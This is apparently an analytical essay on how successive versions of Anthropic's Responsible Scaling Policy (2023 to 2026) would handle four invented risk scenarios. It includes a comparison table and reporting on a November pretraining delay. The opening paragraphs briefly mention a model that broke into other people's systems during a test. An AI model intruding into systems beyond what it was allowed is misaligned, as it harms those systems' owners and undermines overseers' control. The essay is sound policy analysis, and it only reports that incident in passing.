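The policy did not require either stop. Version 3.4 was in force, and hacking ability is not among its capability thresholds. The closest threshold covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for that one Anthropic promises only to report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. The known facts did not fit Appendix A either. Anthropic had no clear evidence of a long lead over every competitor, and after the Hugging Face attack it could hardly have claimed strong evidence that all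 of them had contained the risk.

Anthropic could have continued without breaking the policy. Its statement that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which it was arguably following, left the decision entirely to the company. The May 2025 text probably wouldn't have required these stops either, because Anthropic already had its ASL-3 safeguards in place and section 6.2 dealt with missing safeguards, not with a model that broke into other people's systems during a test.

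In November Anthropic went further and postponed the pretraining of its next model from that month to January. WPXI reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei called the decision a way of holding the company to a higher standard and denied that a particular incident had caused it. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

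This delay is much like the pause Anthropic described in its original 2023 policy, because training would wait for safeguards. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei had raised the safety and security standards Anthropic must meet before training its next generation of models. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal.

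Version 3.4, by contrast, contains no such standard for starting a training run. Anthropic set the standard itself, will judge its own compliance, and could drop the standard without amending the policy. However, Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the company's new voluntary steps over time.

The delay also complicates the argument for the February rewrite, because Anthropic was now slowing down alone. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would lose little influence from a short delay but a great deal from a long one. Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leaders are a few months apart. But if Anthropic can accept a delay of that length, it could have kept a commitment to pause for a limited time instead of removing the general commitment. The announcement did not obviously alarm investors. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent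 higher that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence of the long-run effect.

Amodei proposed legislation to solve the problem of acting alone. His principles included a rule that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Mathur reported that regulators would be able to stop internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, if they found the risk unacceptable. This is close to Anthropic's 2023 commitment, except that it would bind every leading developer and a regulator would decide when to stop.

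## Four situations judged under each text

Anthropic changed its policy so much that the same discovery would have had different consequences in different years. In each of the four invented situations below, Anthropic does only what the wording in force at the time requires.

- Situation A, late security: A model is partway through pretraining when it sets off an alarm for weapons skills. The security safeguards it would need are three months away. A larger training run is due to start next month.
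- Situation B, late filters: The security safeguards are ready for a model with the same skills, but the filters on its answers need another six weeks. Anthropic has not released the model.
- Situation C, a model on sale: Customers have used a model for six months under basic protections. A tester then finds a better way to prompt it, and it turns out to be able to help a novice make a known biological weapon.
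- Situation D, an unwritten level: All the existing safeguards are in place. An unreleased model may be able to help a state's weapons programme, and Anthropic has not written down what protection such a model needs. It wants to train the model further.

Anthropic has had ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, so for the later columns of situations A and B, we assume it can't extend them to the new model in time.

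The 2025 column uses the May text, and the 2026 column uses version 3.4. "Stricter" and "looser" describe a cell relative to the one on its left. A "substitute" is an interim measure. "Appendix A" refers to the 2026 commitments to delay, which depend on competitors.

| Situation | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model in training | Pause the run at once. Lock the weights if the model is already past the next level, and consider deletion. Older models stay on sale. Resume when ASL-3 security is ready and ASL-4 defined, or after a false alarm and a policy update. | Looser on timing, stricter on weights. Training continues until executives decide that the model needs ASL-3. Then pause pretraining, and protect the weights with a substitute or delete them. Resume when ASL-3 security is ready and sufficient. No clear answer on reinforcement learning. | Looser if only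 defences against employees with access are late: no stop. Otherwise the same. | Looser. No stop unless Appendix A applies. Training may continue. |
| A: the next training run | Pause before the model outgrows its security. No clear answer on whether the run may start. Resume on the same terms as the first model. | Stricter on where to stop. The run may start, but pause pretraining at the first model's level. Resume when ASL-3 security is ready and sufficient. | The same, with the same exception for employees with access. | Looser. No stop unless Appendix A applies. The run may start and finish. |
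| B: late filters | Delay the release. Training may continue with internal monitoring. Release when the ASL-3 deployment measures are ready and expert attackers have failed. | Looser if a substitute permits release, but the wording is unclear. Otherwise delay the release. Training may continue. Release when the ASL-3 standard is met and follow-up tests are satisfactory. | The same. | Looser. Probably delay the release until the filters are ready, but a temporary exception may be possible. Training may continue. |
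| C: a model on sale | Stop supplying new customers. Existing customers keep the model, with added safeguards in an emergency. No stated condition for resuming sales, and no clear answer on the weights. | Looser at first, stricter at the end. Sales continue with a substitute. If none is adequate, withdraw the model or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard is missing. A withdrawn model may return when the ASL-3 Deployment Standard is met. | The same. | Looser. No stop. Sales continue while Anthropic adds ASL-3 protections, with no deadline. |
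| D: an unwritten level | Pause training and delay the release. Older models stay on sale. Resume training when the level is defined and its security ready; release when its deployment measures are ready. | Looser. Delay the release until the next thresholds exist and the model is well below them. No clear answer on training. | Stricter on training. Pause it until the safeguards are described. Delay the release, with no stated way to release a model that stays above the threshold. | Looser. No stop unless Appendix A applies. Training and release may continue. |

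### Late security

In 2023 the run in situation A stops when the alarm goes off. In 2024 it stops only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided that the model needs ASL-3 safeguards. Suppose the run took 60 days to reach an effective compute of 1, where it set off the alarm, and the decision takes another 30 days. Under the 2023 text the model stays at 1. Under the 2024 text it can reach

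90 / 60 = 1.5

before anyone has to stop it. The limit on the next run also rises to 1.5, because Anthropic sets that limit by comparison with the first model.

The 2024 text is stricter about existing weights. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic had to tighten their security only if the model had already passed the next level. If the model was only close, its weights could stay under the old security for the three months of the pause. This was reasonable if the safety buffer worked, since the model would not yet be dangerous. The 2024 text has no such buffer, but it requires a substitute for the missing security during those three months.

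The next run is harder to judge under the 2023 text. The general promise to pause "scaling" suggests that Anthropic shouldn't start a larger run. But Anthropic also promised, more specifically, to pause training before a model's capabilities outstripped the company's security, and a new model can do almost nothing when training begins. If the model would take two months to become dangerous and the security will be ready by then, starting the run next month seems consistent with the specific promise.

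Before each run, Anthropic would also forecast the model's capabilities, including how likely it was to reach the next safety level. These forecasts were for executives and the board, and Anthropic said they were "not hard commitments", so the executives could start a run they expected to have to interrupt.

The 2024 text clearly allows the next run to start, but it may require the run to stop at a lower level than the 2023 text does. Suppose that under the 2023 text the new run is tested at 0.5 and then, after a fourfold increase, at 2. The run could pass the first model's level and reach 2 before a test stops it. Under the 2024 text, it has to stop at 1.5. This is a rare case where the later rule is both clearer and stricter, though only for pretraining.

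The public might not learn about any of this. If Anthropic continued training or gave only limited access to a model, it expected to share the details of its tests with a US government body rather than publish them.

The 2025 column differs only if the three months are for controls on employees who have access to the model weights. If the old standard covered those employees, Anthropic would have had to pause pretraining on 13 May 2025 but not on 14 May.

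Under the 2026 policy, weapons skills alone don't require a pause. But if the model is also about to cross the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic clearly has a long lead, Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay "AI development and deployment as needed".

"Development" is broader than "pretraining". It plainly includes reinforcement learning and can include the next run, so in this narrow case the 2026 text settles a question that the 2024 text left open. The 2026 text could also apply before the model is finished, since Anthropic only has to be about to develop one.

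Outside those cases, the public depends on Anthropic's willingness to stop. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". That willingness can have some value. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic's recent setbacks in launching models had caused what Amodei called "costly delays", and the policy had not forced the company to accept them. But she also reported that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced lines. When a pause is voluntary, the company chooses what it covers and when it ends.

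### Late filters

All the texts allow training to continue in situation B, but they differ on who may use the model during the six weeks. Under the 2023 text, the general public has to wait. Under the 2024 text, the public may have to wait only until a crude filter is in place, if the rule on substitutes covers a model that has never been on sale.

Limited access also became easier to grant. The 2023 exception for vetted users might have covered a cancer researcher, but not a bank that wanted help with its accounts. In 2024, Anthropic dropped the condition that the user's work must depend on the dangerous ability, so the bank could qualify if Anthropic had good enough controls on access by the bank's staff.

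This allows a wider range of users but isn't necessarily less safe. The bank has less reason than the cancer researcher to ask dangerous questions, and Anthropic would have to check its controls either way. Still, a company under commercial pressure could supply many more customers during a "delay" than it could in 2023.

The 2026 answer is uncertain for a different reason. Anthropic says that, for models with these weapons skills, it will maintain filters at least as robust as its first ones. This most naturally means that it should not release a new model with these skills without such filters. But a footnote describes this column of plans as an overview that does not indicate "any separate or additional plans", so how firm the promise is depends on the rest of the policy.

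Under the most relevant rule there, if Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it will either follow that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. Anthropic also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but it contrasts these with temporary changes. Six weeks without filters would presumably count as temporary.

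So Anthropic could argue that it may release the model now, disclose the missing filters, and add them later. This argument is not very appealing, since a novice could get dangerous help during those six weeks. Anthropic might also have to publish an analysis of the model's risks at release, but neither rule clearly requires it to finish the filters first.

### A model already on sale

If someone tries to buy access the day after the discovery in situation C, Anthropic refuses under the 2023 text. Under the 2024 and 2025 texts, it may sell them access while it works on a substitute. Under the 2026 text, it may sell them access without first having to find a substitute of equal strength.

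If the person is an attacker, the 2023 text is clearly the safest at this point. The treatment is different if the attacker was already a customer. In 2023, Anthropic promised to have a procedure for restricting access if nothing else could deal with an extreme emergency. This meant it could cut customers off, but Anthropic didn't say when it would. The 2024 rule on withdrawal is stricter.

The 2023 text also came closer than the 2024 standard to setting a deadline for fixing a newly discovered weakness in an ASL-3 model. Anthropic gave the example of fixing it within half the time in which a catastrophe could realistically occur. If an attacker would need 60 days to turn the model's help into a weapon, Anthropic would have 30 days. That estimate might be badly wrong, but people could at least argue about a number. The 2024 standard instead required Anthropic to fix weaknesses "promptly enough"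 that the system as a whole would not meaningfully help an attacker cause a catastrophe.

The 2023 procedure for a model on sale deals with customers but not with locking the weights. Elsewhere, the 2023 policy requires ASL-3 security for storing an ASL-3 model, so Anthropic would have had to act if that security was missing, but the policy does not specify how. The 2024 policy is stricter because it specifies a secure substitute or deletion.

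Situation C might have arisen in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic sold under ASL-2 safeguards while Opus 4 had ASL-3 safeguards. If Sonnet 4 had turned out to be more dangerous than its tests showed, Anthropic would already have had suitable filters and security in place for Opus 4. It might have extended them to Sonnet 4 within days, in which case the rest of section 6.2 would hardly have mattered.

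The existing safeguards also make the 2026 text less alarming than "no stop" sounds, because Anthropic plans to give ASL-3 protections to any model with this ability. But the text sets no deadline for adding them, and Anthropic may take a long time to tell the public that a model has the ability. A Risk Report covers the company's position on a date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report covers Anthropic's position on 1 March and comes out on 31 March, and Anthropic discovers the ability on 2 March. Anthropic may include the discovery in that report but doesn't have to. If it doesn't, the next report could appear as late as 30 September, almost seven months after the discovery.

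Anthropic also publishes analyses between reports, but only for new releases and riskier internal models, so a discovery about a model that has been on sale for months probably wouldn't require one.

### An unwritten level

Situation D could have arisen, because Anthropic never wrote a full set of ASL-4 safeguards before it replaced the policy in 2026. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, so it would probably have broken that promise before reaching this situation. It would still have had to stop, because it wrote that warning signs of ASL-4 would "necessitate pausing training" if the corresponding safeguards were not in place. To end the pause, Anthropic would have had to put the security in place as well as define ASL-4.

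In October 2024, even the thresholds for ASL-4 had not been written. The policy required Anthropic to test any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards against these "forthcoming" thresholds before releasing it, so the release would have to wait until they existed. It is less clear whether training would have to pause too. The policy allowed Anthropic to continue training more capable models while it kept testing them, and the clause on late safeguards concerned only ASL-3, whose safeguards are ready in this situation.

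By May 2025 Anthropic had written a threshold that fits the model but had not described the safeguards. Taken literally, its promise to describe them in time means it can't train the model further until it does. This is stricter than the 2024 text but much looser than the 2023 text, because describing safeguards is much quicker than building them. Once Anthropic has described them, only the broad promise to keep risk acceptable clearly restricts further training.

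Section 6.1 blocks the release more firmly because the model is too close to the next thresholds. Finishing the ASL-4 safeguards ought to permit a release, but Anthropic had not yet written that into the section. It would have had to amend the policy, presumably while writing the missing standard.

In 2026 Anthropic removed the problem by dropping its promise to write the next level. In situation D it already has the ASL-3 protections, so under its own plan it may only need to extend them to more uses. It can continue without making the stronger safety argument that it recommends to the industry.

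The change has some merit, since a good argument about a particular model may protect people better than a list of controls written years earlier. But Anthropic could have kept the pause and changed the condition for ending it, by promising not to train or release the model until it had made such an argument.
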